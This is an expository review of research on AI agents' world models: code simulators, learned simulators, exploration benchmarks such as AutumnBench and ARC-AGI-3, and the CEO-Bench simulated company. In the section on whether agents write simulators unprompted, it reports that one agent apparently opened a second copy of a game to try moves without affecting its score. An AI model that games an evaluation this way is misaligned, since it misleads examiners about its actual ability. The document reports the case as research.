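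The contest with Gemini doesn't show how much the world model itself helped, because only one side had a search algorithm. It is also weak evidence about whether a language model would choose to use such a program. The researchers designed the system so that Gemini wrote the code before play began and the search algorithm then used it to choose every move.

### Rare rules and missing rules

Gemini also had the written rules, which no one can supply for a set of customers. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested what happens when the rules are incomplete. In one small board game, a tie-break rule decided 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. When the description left out this rule, GPT-5.4 could write a program that passed every test on random games. The program was right about more than 98 per cent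 of the positions that its planner considered, but it lost games it should have won. To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín used a program that lacked only the tie-break rule. It scored 40.4 per cent against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent for evenly matched players.

If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, the chance that a record of N games contains no example of it is

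P(rule never appears) = (1 − r)^N

The chance that the tests miss a program without the tie-break rule is 88 per cent with a record of five games and 8 per cent with a hundred. However, the larger record did not help the language model write a better program. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version did not work out the missing rule even from examples that Aguilar Martín chose to illustrate it. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules into code rather than inferring them.

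The subscription business could have the same problem. If nearly all its records come from ordinary weeks at ordinary prices, a program can reproduce them almost perfectly and still mispredict the effect of the one price rise that decides whether the company survives.

### Code and causal graphs in a simulated business

Businesses also involve randomness, which a single deterministic program can't capture. CASSANDRA, a system by Lymperopoulos and colleagues, uses code only for the deterministic parts, such as whether the company can afford a purchase and what it owes in wages. When a prediction fails, the language model proposes several changes, each to one function. The system keeps a change only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of transitions, which guards against repairs that work only for a single case.

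For the random parts, such as customer numbers and satisfaction, CASSANDRA uses a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The language model proposes arrows from a written description of the business. A search procedure then adds and removes arrows to maximise

score = fit to the data − λ₁ · (arrows / variables²) + λ₂ · log(plausibility)

The second term favours simpler graphs. Plausibility is the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the graph agrees with the description. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. Finally, a small neural network learns how each variable depends on its causes.

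In the coffee shop example, the search found that higher satisfaction brings in more customers on the same day, which was not in the description. It also added a false arrow to the graph between the coffee and milk stocks. Anyone can see both the discovery and the error because the graph is explicit.

This graph led to far better plans than one that linked the variables in an arbitrary chain, but the two models predicted the next day about equally well. The typical error in customer numbers was 32.6 with this graph and 30.3 with the chain, and Lymperopoulos and colleagues found no statistical difference in overall accuracy. Next-day predictions alone therefore could not show which model would make money. The shop changes gradually, so a model can predict tomorrow from today without knowing what causes what, but a planner needs to know the causes to compare actions that would change the usual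 pattern.

These experiments gave the agents a lot of help. In the coffee shop, every planner used the real simulator for the deterministic effects, so the experiment tested only the graphs. In the theme park, the training data came from a planner with access to the real simulator, and the agents always opened new rides and shops at the maximum price. CASSANDRA's high survival rate there is therefore weak evidence that it learned what visitors would pay.

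The theme park also had an undocumented formula that made duplicate rides add less and less excitement. A version of WorldCoder using GPT-4.1 mini never found it and stopped improving when its program explained 86.7 per cent of the training transitions.

### Discovering rules without a description

Schema's results are the strongest evidence that newer agents can infer rules they haven't been told. Zeng and colleagues tested it mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where the score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent with Schema and 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, an ordinary coding system that let it take notes and run programs. The model may have seen the games in training, because they were public before its release, but that alone can't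 explain the difference, since both systems used the same model.

Schema's agent decides which experiments to run, writes and repairs the program, and chooses how to search it. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 |
| No replay of the record | 62.3 |
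| No search inside the program | 59.2 |
| Written notes instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check after each action | 52.4 |

Replaying the record stops the agent from forgetting old evidence. In one game without replay, the agent revised its program to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with the full record fell from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent.

A rule in a program can also be useful in new places. In a large three-dimensional maze, an agent using GPT-6 Astra learned that the player slides on ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a different room with an ice maze, added the room's layout to its program and planned a 38-move route. Every prediction along the route was correct. A table of past transitions couldn't have produced the route, because the agent had never made those moves in that room. By then, the system had condensed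 the model's conversation history at least 20 times, so the program had preserved a rule that the model might otherwise have lost.

Schema's success doesn't necessarily contradict Aguilar Martín's result. Schema used more capable models in most of its tests, and its agent could run experiments when it was unsure, while GPT-5.4 had to work from the examples it received. The puzzle games are also deterministic, so a single failed prediction proves that the program is wrong, whereas a failed prediction about real customers might only be due to chance. If 100 customers each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving each month, the business will lose ten a month on average, but 14 or more in about one month in eight. An agent that rewrote its program after every such month would be fitting noise.

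### Language models as simulators

A language model can also act as the simulator itself. The Qwen Team trained two models to do this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). Each receives a description of the environment, the interaction so far and the agent's latest action, and writes what the agent would see next. The training data included more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, such as command-line terminals, websites and Android phones. For example, a model given a Python script can predict that the script will run out of memory and can write the resulting error message.

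This approach works where writing a program would be impractical, and one model can cover many environments. It can also simulate conditions on request, such as a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. The Qwen Team used such a model to generate practice environments for other agents, and found that training an agent to predict the next observation improved its later performance.

But an examiner can see only the model's prediction and any reasoning it writes out. To measure accuracy, the Qwen Team had a language model compare predictions with real observations on five criteria. This comparison can show that a prediction is wrong, but not which rule produced it. In the subscription example, before the business had ever cut its price, an examiner could read the first program's formula, enter a price cut and see that the program predicts every lost customer will return. A language model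 would also answer a question about a price cut, but its answer might not show how it would predict the effect of the next one.

Errors also accumulate when a language model predicts one step at a time. If each prediction has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, only 36 per cent of 20-step forecasts will be right at every step. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, programs reproduced all 24 of the 20-step test sequences exactly, while a language model predicting each step reproduced none. The language models in that study were small, and larger ones would presumably predict more steps before making a mistake. But when a model with only 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, none handled every case correctly, even though they all passed the study's checks.

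Simulators also have difficulty with changes that don't appear on screen. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The computer displays nothing, but an attempt to open the file many steps later should fail. A language model that is given only the screen output can easily miss this. The paper's system, Trace2Env, gives the language model an explicit list of what is currently true and a "worldbook" of rules and examples taken from past records. Each rule cites the records that support it. People can therefore check whether the simulator has registered the deletion and where a rule came from, although the language model still determines what happens next.

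Programs can keep track of hidden facts too. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that simulate seven text environments, using only records of observations and actions. Each program keeps a summary of what might be true, such as the words still possible in the guessing game Wordle, and updates it after every observation. Agents that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time on average, at least as often as agents that used a language model to make the predictions.

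When Bai and colleagues let the programs memorise exact wording from the records, the programs' predictions matched the real text more closely but led to worse decisions. As in the coffee shop, a model's accuracy at predicting observations was a poor guide to its usefulness for choosing actions.

### Whether agents would write a simulator unprompted

In all of these studies, researchers either told the agent to write a simulator or built a system that depended on one. The results show that agents can write simulators, but not that they would if they were free to choose their own methods.

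Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether requiring a coding agent to maintain a simulator helps it play the ARC-AGI-3 games. Of the four versions tested, one only had to keep a written description of how the game worked, and another also had to maintain a simulator. With GPT-5.5, the simulator requirement lowered the score from 58.9 to 51.2 per cent at one level of reasoning effort and from 72.5 to 69.7 per cent at a higher one. The best version added tools for replaying the record of play and instructions to simplify the simulator. It scored 74.8 per cent at the higher effort, but cost more than three times as much to run as the version with only the written description.

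With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed all 183 levels in 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Again, the games were public before the model's release. The agent could also write temporary scripts, so it may have used code to solve the games, but the result shows that a capable agent can do very well without maintaining a simulator. Schema's larger benefit from a program came with a weaker model on the longest games, where written notes may be harder to keep straight. A simulator may be worth asking for even if it doesn't improve an agent's score, because an examiner can test it.

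Some agents do look for a simulator without being told to. Rodionov's earlier paper, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), reports that one agent using GPT-5.4 apparently opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. An examiner who saw only its moves in the scored game might have credited it with an accurate world model. Some agents in CEO-BENCH wrote forecasting code without instructions, which is better evidence that agents are inclined to build their own models.

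## Tests that change the question after the agent has explored

An examiner can read a simulator that an agent has written, but many agents don't write one. Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals, so they first let an animal learn its way around a place. Then they change something and watch what the animal does next.

### Latent learning and revaluation

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the classic experiment in 1930. Their rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found no food for the first ten days and made many wrong turns. Food appeared on day 11, and on day 12 these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had always found it. They had evidently learned the layout without a reward, which psychologists call *latent learning*. Tolman later argued that rats form a "cognitive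 map", which they can use to reach a goal they didn't have when they formed it.

*Revaluation* tests change one part of a familiar problem and check whether the animal works out the consequences. Suppose a rat can choose between two doors, each opening onto a corridor. The left corridor leads to room A, which has ten pieces of food, and the right one leads to room B, which has two. The experimenter could empty room A and put the rat directly into it to see that the food is gone. Or the experimenter could leave the food in place, reconnect the corridors so that the left one leads to room B and the right one to room A, and put the rat into each corridor to see where it now leads. Either way, the right door becomes the better choice, but the rat hasn't walked through either door since the change.

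A rat that has only learned "go left" will fail both tests. A rat with a map will pass both, because it can put the new fact together with what it already knows. There is also a shortcut between the two, which researchers call the *successor representation*. The animal remembers where each choice usually ends up, and separately how good each place is:

value of a choice = Σ (expected visits to each place) × (reward at that place)

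At first, going left is worth 1 × 10 = 10. If the food in room A disappears, that value drops to zero at once and the rat goes right. If the corridors change instead, the rat still remembers that left ends in room A, so it values left at 10 and goes the wrong way. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, which suggests that they partly rely on this shortcut too.

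The subscription business could face either kind of change. If its owners start to value the number of subscribers instead of revenue, only the reward changes. If its payment provider starts to email customers before each renewal, a price rise will probably drive more of them away. An agent that had only memorised "a $5 rise loses 8 per cent of customers" could still use that figure to pursue the new goal, but the figure would probably be too low once the emails began.

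In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues gave tests like these to eight language models, including GPT-4. Their prompts described rooms, the connections between them and the rewards inside, and some then changed a reward or a connection. The models managed some of the simpler layouts, but they also proposed moves between unconnected rooms and went in loops. The study concluded that the models had no general ability to plan with a cognitive map. These models are now several generations old. They also received the layout as text, so the study tested their ability to use a map more than their ability to learn one by exploring.

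### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues built exploration into a general testing procedure called WorldTest. In the interaction phase, the agent explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no reward or goal, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. When the agent decides it is ready, the test phase puts it in a changed version of the environment and gives it a goal.

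The procedure is a function

τ(M, ξ) → (M′, R, H)

where M is the environment the agent explored, ξ is the specific question, M′ is the changed environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps allowed. For the subscription business, M would be the market, where the agent could experiment with prices without having to make a profit. The question ξ might be what to charge after the Standard plan disappears. M′ would be the market without that plan, R the revenue and H twelve weeks. Before exploring, the agent would know that it was going to face some change to the menu, but not which one.

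The test measures only the agent's behavior, so it works equally well for a person, a language model and an agent that writes simulators. It also partly meets the many-goals condition in the theorem by Richens and colleagues.

AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds. Most are 16 by 16 cells, with at most five types of object. They include arcade-style games, simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim, and 17 of them involve randomness. A player can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, wait or reset. Each world comes with three problems, 129 in all:

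- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a sequence with some parts hidden, then chooses which of six pictures shows the hidden part of the last frame.
- In *change detection*, one rule of the world changes while the agent is playing, and the agent has to say when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an answer before the change.
- In *planning*, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

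These problems require using the same knowledge in different ways. Suppose clicking on a cell drops a block, which falls until it lands on something. An agent that knows this can predict where a hidden block is, notice when blocks start to pass through each other, and build a tower. An agent that has only learned that clicking makes blocks appear at the bottom might predict many frames correctly, but it could not plan the tower.

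### How people and models explored

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People outscored the models in every environment and on all three kinds of problem. Randomness doesn't explain the models' lower scores, because the models did better in the random environments, while people scored about the same with and without randomness. In 18 of the 43 environments, scores did not rise steadily with model cost.

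However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile among the twenty people who attempted it, rather than a typical person's score. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile because low scores from online volunteers often reflect a lack of effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, the human score is 100 per cent as long as five of the twenty succeed. If everyone had a 40 per cent chance of solving each problem, the overall human score would be about 95 per cent. An equally able model would score 40 per cent, because each model had only one attempt per problem. The result shows what engaged people can do, but the size of the gap between people and models is hard to interpret.

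The records of how people and models explored are less affected by this problem. People reset at least once in every environment. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments, and o3, the model that skipped resets least often, never reset in three. A reset allows a controlled experiment, because the agent can return to the same starting state and repeat its actions with one change. People often did something like this. Their actions before and after a reset had an average overlap of 0.637 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.188 to 0.360 for the models.

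Waiting is also informative, because it shows what happens when the player does nothing. Resets and waits each made up about 12.5 per cent of the distinct actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7 per cent for every model. This comparison is weaker because it counts each distinct action once, so a model that clicks on many different cells has a low share of resets no matter how often it resets. The human version of the game also ran in real time and recorded a wait whenever someone did nothing.

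People reset more and learned more than the models, but Warrier and colleagues didn't vary the number of resets, so they don't claim to know how much of the gap resets explain. An obvious next experiment is to require the models to reset and check whether their scores improve.

The models also failed to revise rules they had inferred while exploring. In masked-frame prediction, the test sequence sometimes contradicted one of these rules, and models often noted the contradiction in their written reasoning but used the rule anyway. Poor exploration might explain why a model inferred the wrong rule, but it doesn't explain why the model kept using that rule after seeing evidence against it.

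### ARC-AGI-3

Current models are far more capable than the five tested on AutumnBench, so their results on ARC-AGI-3 are a better guide to what agents can now do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes puzzle games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click. The player has to discover what the actions do, which objects matter and how to win.

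Each new level in an ARC-AGI-3 game changes the problem, although the benchmark, unlike WorldTest, doesn't separate exploration from testing. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules that the player should have learned earlier. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to copy existing games. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that a player couldn't pass any later level by luck.

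The score rewards efficiency. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the score for a completed level falls with the square of the number of actions:

level score = (h / a)²

where h is roughly the median number of actions that people needed and a is the number the agent took. A cap stops very fast agents from scoring above 100 per cent overall. If people needed 20 actions, an agent that spent ten extra actions on experiments would score 44 per cent, and one that spent twenty would score 25. Thinking and running programs cost nothing. The best strategy is therefore to learn as much as possible from each action, and an agent that learns the rules perfectly but slowly gets a low score.

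When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays to find out why. Most often, the models understood what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two to copy the target pattern.

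In another replay, Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter there, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push them. The model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. An examiner who saw only the first level could reasonably have concluded that the model understood the game.

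### The best results and how agents reached them

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of games that aren't public. It used the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Provider Adapter. There the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, condensed when the conversation gets long.

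By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports much lower scores in the standard harness, of 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 with an adapter.

It isn't obvious which figure to use, but the higher one seems more relevant to whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the high score to the software. But the adapter tells the model nothing about the game. It only stops the model from losing what it has already worked out, and people playing the games don't forget their reasoning after every move either. The lower figure is a reasonable measure of how well the model manages with a poor memory.

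These agents don't seem to have needed simulators. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Such notes are an explicit world model that people can read but a computer can't run to check a prediction. ARC Prize mentions solvers written as code only for a separate set-up. Schema's simulators brought Claude Fable 5 to a similar score on the public games, but the models and games were different, so the two results don't show which method is better.

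A middle course also works fairly well with a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test their ideas with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. This system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard using a compressed open-weight model with no internet access. The list of rejected hypotheses should help with the failure that Warrier and colleagues saw, in which a model goes back to a rule that the evidence has ruled out.

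Near-perfect scores on unseen games would be hard to explain without something like a world model, because the agents have to work out the rules and the goal, then apply them to new layouts in about as few moves as people need. ARC Prize itself notes that the evidence is limited because the games are deterministic and their rules and goals are fixed.

### Accurate prediction without a coherent model

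Models trained only to predict sequences can perform well without a coherent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always suggested a legal next turn, even though they had not learned a coherent street map.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing routes. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow all the same onward journeys, while routes that end at different corners should differ in some of the journeys they allow. The networks often got these comparisons wrong. The map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

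This made little difference on ordinary journeys. But when the researchers forced detours on about one turn in a hundred, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A detour is a natural test of a map because anyone who knows the streets can find another way. Networks trained on random journeys formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random journeys cover streets that a sensible driver would avoid.

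Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has discovered Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. Their network predicted orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned something that worked for orbits and didn't carry over to forces.

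Both papers are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply a coherent model, but weaker evidence that the networks had no model at all. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws could predict the planets' positions well without knowing anything about the forces involved, and we would still say that person had a model of the solar system. The further training also tests what the network can easily learn to do with its knowledge, so the network could contain relevant information that this procedure missed.

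The taxi networks might have mapped the busiest streets accurately and the rest badly, much like the agents in Lu and colleagues' maze. One failed test can show that a model is wrong somewhere, but finding out how much of it is right takes many tests in different places.

### Telling poor exploration from poor modelling

Changing the question after exploration rules out some heuristics. An agent can't succeed on AutumnBench by repeating whatever brought the most reward, because exploration there gives no reward. A memorised sequence of winning moves doesn't help on a new level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Predicting that things will go on as usual fails in change detection, and the taxi networks' heuristics failed on detours.

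Other heuristics can still work when the question changes after exploration. An agent can sometimes pick the right picture out of six because the others look odd. In a small world without randomness, an agent that remembers everything it saw could reach a target arrangement by retracing its steps, if it had seen that arrangement before. An agent might also recognise a familiar type of game and assume the same rules apply. GPT-5.5 constantly tried to explain new games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Pong, which worked badly because the designers had avoided such similarities. The same approach would often work for businesses, because most of them resemble other businesses.

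A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent can fail at exploring, drawing the right conclusions, remembering them or planning. OpenAI found an example of lost memory when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), letting the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations tripled its score. It then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

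Planning can also fail when an agent's model fits every transition recorded so far. When Zeng and colleagues removed Schema's planning tools, an agent reached the fifth level of one game with a program that correctly reproduced all 252 recorded transitions. It then worked out its route by hand and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. Under the squared scoring rule, that difference could cut the level's score by as much as 92 per cent.

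Exploration is the most troublesome of these, because an agent that explores badly ends up with a worse model even if it draws the best possible conclusions from what it saw. Zeng and colleagues' results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, show how much the method of investigation matters. In one of these games, the agent asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives. With Schema, the same model at the same effort won 19 games and lost 34 lives. Schema also checks and stores the agent's conclusions, so better exploration may account for only part of the improvement.

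An examiner could separate exploration from inference by giving every participant the same record. A model would receive a log of a person's experiments on AutumnBench, including the resets, and then answer the test questions. If its score rose to the person's level, its own exploration was the problem. If it still failed, it either couldn't draw the right conclusions from good evidence or couldn't act on them. The reverse experiment would give people a model's log, with hundreds of scattered clicks and no resets. They might do much worse than they did on their own.

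## CEO-Bench, a simulated company with hidden customer preferences

CEO-Bench gives language models a simulated company and lets them decide how to find out what its customers want. The company has to pay for its experiments and can't start again after a mistake, and its customers' preferences change while the model is learning about them. In grid worlds and puzzle games, an agent can explore with little penalty, and the rules mostly stay the same.

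### The company and its market

Chen and colleagues released the simulator in June 2026. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

The agent can take any number of steps in each simulated week. It writes Python scripts that use 34 tools to set prices and discounts, buy advertising, pay for product development and support, and negotiate with business customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables, with records of subscriptions, payments, support tickets and past advertising, and read a simulated social-media feed. When a new week begins, the software that runs the agent clears its earlier actions from the prompt and keeps only the instructions and a memory file. The agent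 then has to relearn anything about its customers that it didn't save in that file.

The market consists of 26 customer groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Members of a group have similar but not identical budgets, standards and habits. These preferences drift over time, faster in some groups than in others. A simulated business cycle also changes what customers will pay, and the agent sees the economic figures only after a delay.

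From time to time a competitor improves its product, which raises the quality that NovaMind's customers expect. The size of the rise depends partly on the agent's own work, because the competitor can match a random 20 to 50 per cent of NovaMind's accumulated general improvements. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy. The task became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor.

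The simulated customers behave according to formulas. The researchers chose this design, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, to avoid a weakness they saw in a simulated vending-machine business, where a language model plays the supplier and can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. The formulas also give every hidden preference a true value, as in the flight task.

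### When a customer subscribes

Each customer has a budget, which is the most they will pay per month, and a *participation curve*, which gives the lowest quality they will accept at each price:

required quality = q_min + (q_max − q_min) · ψ(price / budget)

Here q_min and q_max are the customer's lowest and highest standards, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the price approaches the budget. The simulator builds ψ from two S-shaped curves, one for low prices and one for high prices, so a customer's standard can increase slightly when the price rises from $10 to $15 and much more when it rises from $35 to $40.

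The customer compares this requirement with the quality they experience. Experienced quality depends on the product, outages, unresolved support problems, usage limits and in-app advertising, and it rises the longer the customer has been subscribed. The customer looks at every plan within their budget and chooses the one whose experienced quality exceeds the requirement by the most. If no plan meets the requirement, they don't subscribe or, if they already have, they cancel on their next billing day.

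Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer has a budget of $40 and standards that run from 20 to 80 on a scale of 100. Let the two S-shaped curves count equally:

ψ(x) = ½ · S(10(x − 0.4)) + ½ · S(10(x − 0.9)), with S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With three plans on offer, the customer's calculation is:

| Plan | Price | Required quality | Experienced quality | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $20 | 42.5 | 45 | 2.5 |
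| Standard | $30 | 54.6 | 60 | 5.4 |
| Premium | $40 | 71.9 | 70 | −1.9 |

The customer takes Standard. If the agent raises Standard to $35, the required quality rises to 62.9, which Standard doesn't reach, and the customer moves to Basic. Some weeks later, a competitor's new product raises all the customer's requirements by 4 points. Basic now falls short by 1.5, and the customer cancels. At the old price of $30, Standard would still have had a surplus of 1.4, so the customer would have stayed.

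The billing records show that a customer downgraded to Basic at $20 and then cancelled. An agent that looked only at the cancellation might conclude that $20 was too much for Basic and cut the price. Returning Standard to $30 would have kept the customer and earned more. To work this out, the agent has to connect two events several weeks apart and know about a third, the competitor's launch, that isn't in the billing records.

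Customers in CEO-Bench always take the best plan instead of following the noisy-choice rule. The noise comes from a random share of each group leaving in each billing period for reasons unrelated to the company, such as a budget freeze. These departures are as common among delighted customers as among barely satisfied ones, whereas under the noisy-choice rule, people with a large surplus hardly ever cancel. An agent that assumed that rule would therefore take some of these cancellations as a sign that its customers liked the product less than they did.

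The evidence also arrives slowly. If customers pay every 30 days, only about 23 per cent reach a billing day in the week after a price rise, so an agent that checks the results after one week will miss more than three-quarters of the cancellations. The social-media feed is quicker but biased, because the simulator is more likely to show posts from unhappy, influential or newly acquired customers.

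Business customers reveal more, because they bargain. If they reject an offer, they may reply with a price of their own:

counteroffer = M − γ^r · (M − f·M)

where M is the highest price they would accept for that quality, f sets their opening position, γ sets how fast they give ground and r counts the turns. For example, with M at $50 per seat, f at 0.6 and γ at 0.5, a customer would name $30, then $40, then $45. Each step is half the size of the one before, so the remaining steps add up to $5 and the customer's limit is $50. An agent that noticed the pattern could work out a hidden preference exactly from three replies, as long as quality and expectations didn't change in the meantime. One that accepted the first counteroffer would give up $20 a seat. Waiting has its own risk, since replies take time and customers stop answering after a set number of turns.

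### What the agents' code estimated and assumed

Chen and colleagues asked every agent for a four-week cash forecast each week. Without being told to, some agents also wrote a simulation to predict their cash, looked more than four weeks ahead and studied failed negotiations.

The best example in the June version of the paper is a small code world model that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote on day 77, though it was free to work in any way it liked. The script sorts subscribers by the week they joined, then simulates each day by adding new customers, collecting payments and removing people who leave. It reports the result after 1, 4, 12 and 26 weeks.

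The script takes its starting cash of $1,269,489 and the numbers of existing subscribers from the company's records. It predicts new leads, meaning people who show interest, with the formula

leads = (4.25 · advertising^0.71 + 0.0132 · subscribers) × share of market not yet reached

Some of the constants are odd-looking, which suggests that the agent fitted them to past results, while the other numbers look like judgements. In the "disaster" scenario, the market contains 260,000 people, 62 per cent of leads subscribe, and 25 per cent of subscribers leave at their first renewal and 8 per cent at each later one. In the "pessimistic" scenario, the market contains 320,000 people and the percentages are 68, 18 and 6. The agent forecast that after 26 weeks the company would have a debt of $8.4 million in the disaster scenario, $9.0 million in cash in the base case and $30.0 million in cash in the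 optimistic one.

A range that wide can hardly be wrong, but it can still help an agent decide how much risk to take. The script gives the scenarios no probabilities, so the range isn't a belief in the Bayesian sense. If the agent later saw 20 per cent of customers leave at their first renewal, it would have to decide for itself how far to move from one scenario to another.

The script also models growth without modeling preferences, since its loss rates are fixed inputs that don't depend on price. If the agent had raised the price by $5 in the script, the script would have predicted the same number of customers, each paying more. The simulator would have removed every customer whose participation curve the new price didn't satisfy. The agent may have known this and allowed for it elsewhere.

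The script's formula for leads assumes that doubling the advertising budget brings in 64 per cent more leads from advertising, but in the simulator it brings in twice as many, other things being equal. Returns in the simulator fall only as the group fills up with current subscribers, and a customer who leaves makes room again. The script instead treats everyone already reached as no longer available. The agent may have raised its spending while the market was filling and attributed the falling returns to the spending. Its formula could then have fitted past results quite well but still been a poor guide to setting the budget.

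In another example in the revised paper, Opus 4.8 grouped subscribers by whether they had renewed and used these loyalty groups to estimate the next week's cash. The groups account for differences in renewal rates that a single average would miss. Suppose 13 per cent of customers leave at their first renewal and 4 per cent at later ones. If 1,000 bills are due, 400 of them first renewals, the company will keep 924 customers. After an advertising campaign, 800 of the next 1,000 bills might be first renewals, and the company would keep only 888. An agent that used the average rate from the first 1,000 bills would still expect 924.

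In CEO-Bench, customers who have renewed are less likely to leave for two reasons. The least satisfied customers tend to leave first, and the simulator also makes the product feel better to customers the longer they stay. The forecast is the same whichever reason matters more, but the effect of a discount is not. A discount that gets new customers past their first renewal may only delay their departure if the early loss of dissatisfied customers matters more, but it may keep them if the effect of staying longer does. Grouping customers by whether they have renewed can't show which reason matters more, but the agent could have found out by giving the discount to a random half of new customers.

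Claude Fable 5 modelled billing cohorts, which are sets of customers who pay on the same days, through to the last day of the run under several assumptions about customer losses. Payments due after the run ends, such as on day 505, add nothing to the score. An agent with such a schedule can work out when a new customer is no longer worth the cost of acquiring them, whereas an agent following a rule such as "keep advertising while cash is growing" would spend money to the end. The billing dates in this kind of model come from the records and are nearly certain, but the customer losses are uncertain and depend on what customers want.

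GPT-5.5 made the clearest attempt to find a hidden preference, in the June version. On day 133, it searched the records of its negotiations with business customers and sorted its offers by customer group, plan and outcome. In one group, it had closed 154 deals for the middle plan, at prices as low as $1.69 a seat. In another, 403 of 413 negotiations had failed and the rest were still open. Its latest offers to the second group for the same plan had averaged about $40 and never gone below $39.

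Here the agent was clearly trying to find out what customers would pay. The failed offers suggest that most of the second group had a limit below $39 for a product of that quality, so the agent had good reason to try a lower price. But the limit might have been $35 or $5. The part of the script that Chen and colleagues print compares averages of the agent's own offers. It does not fit a curve relating price to quality or extrapolate from the customers' counteroffers, which could have located each customer's limit much more precisely.

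All these scripts contain real information about the market, including some about customers' hidden traits. Most of them predict how many customers will join and leave if things continue as they are, without modeling the reasons. The scripts are good evidence that strong agents build models of their business when they need them, but weaker evidence that agents represent why a customer stays.

### Measures of skill

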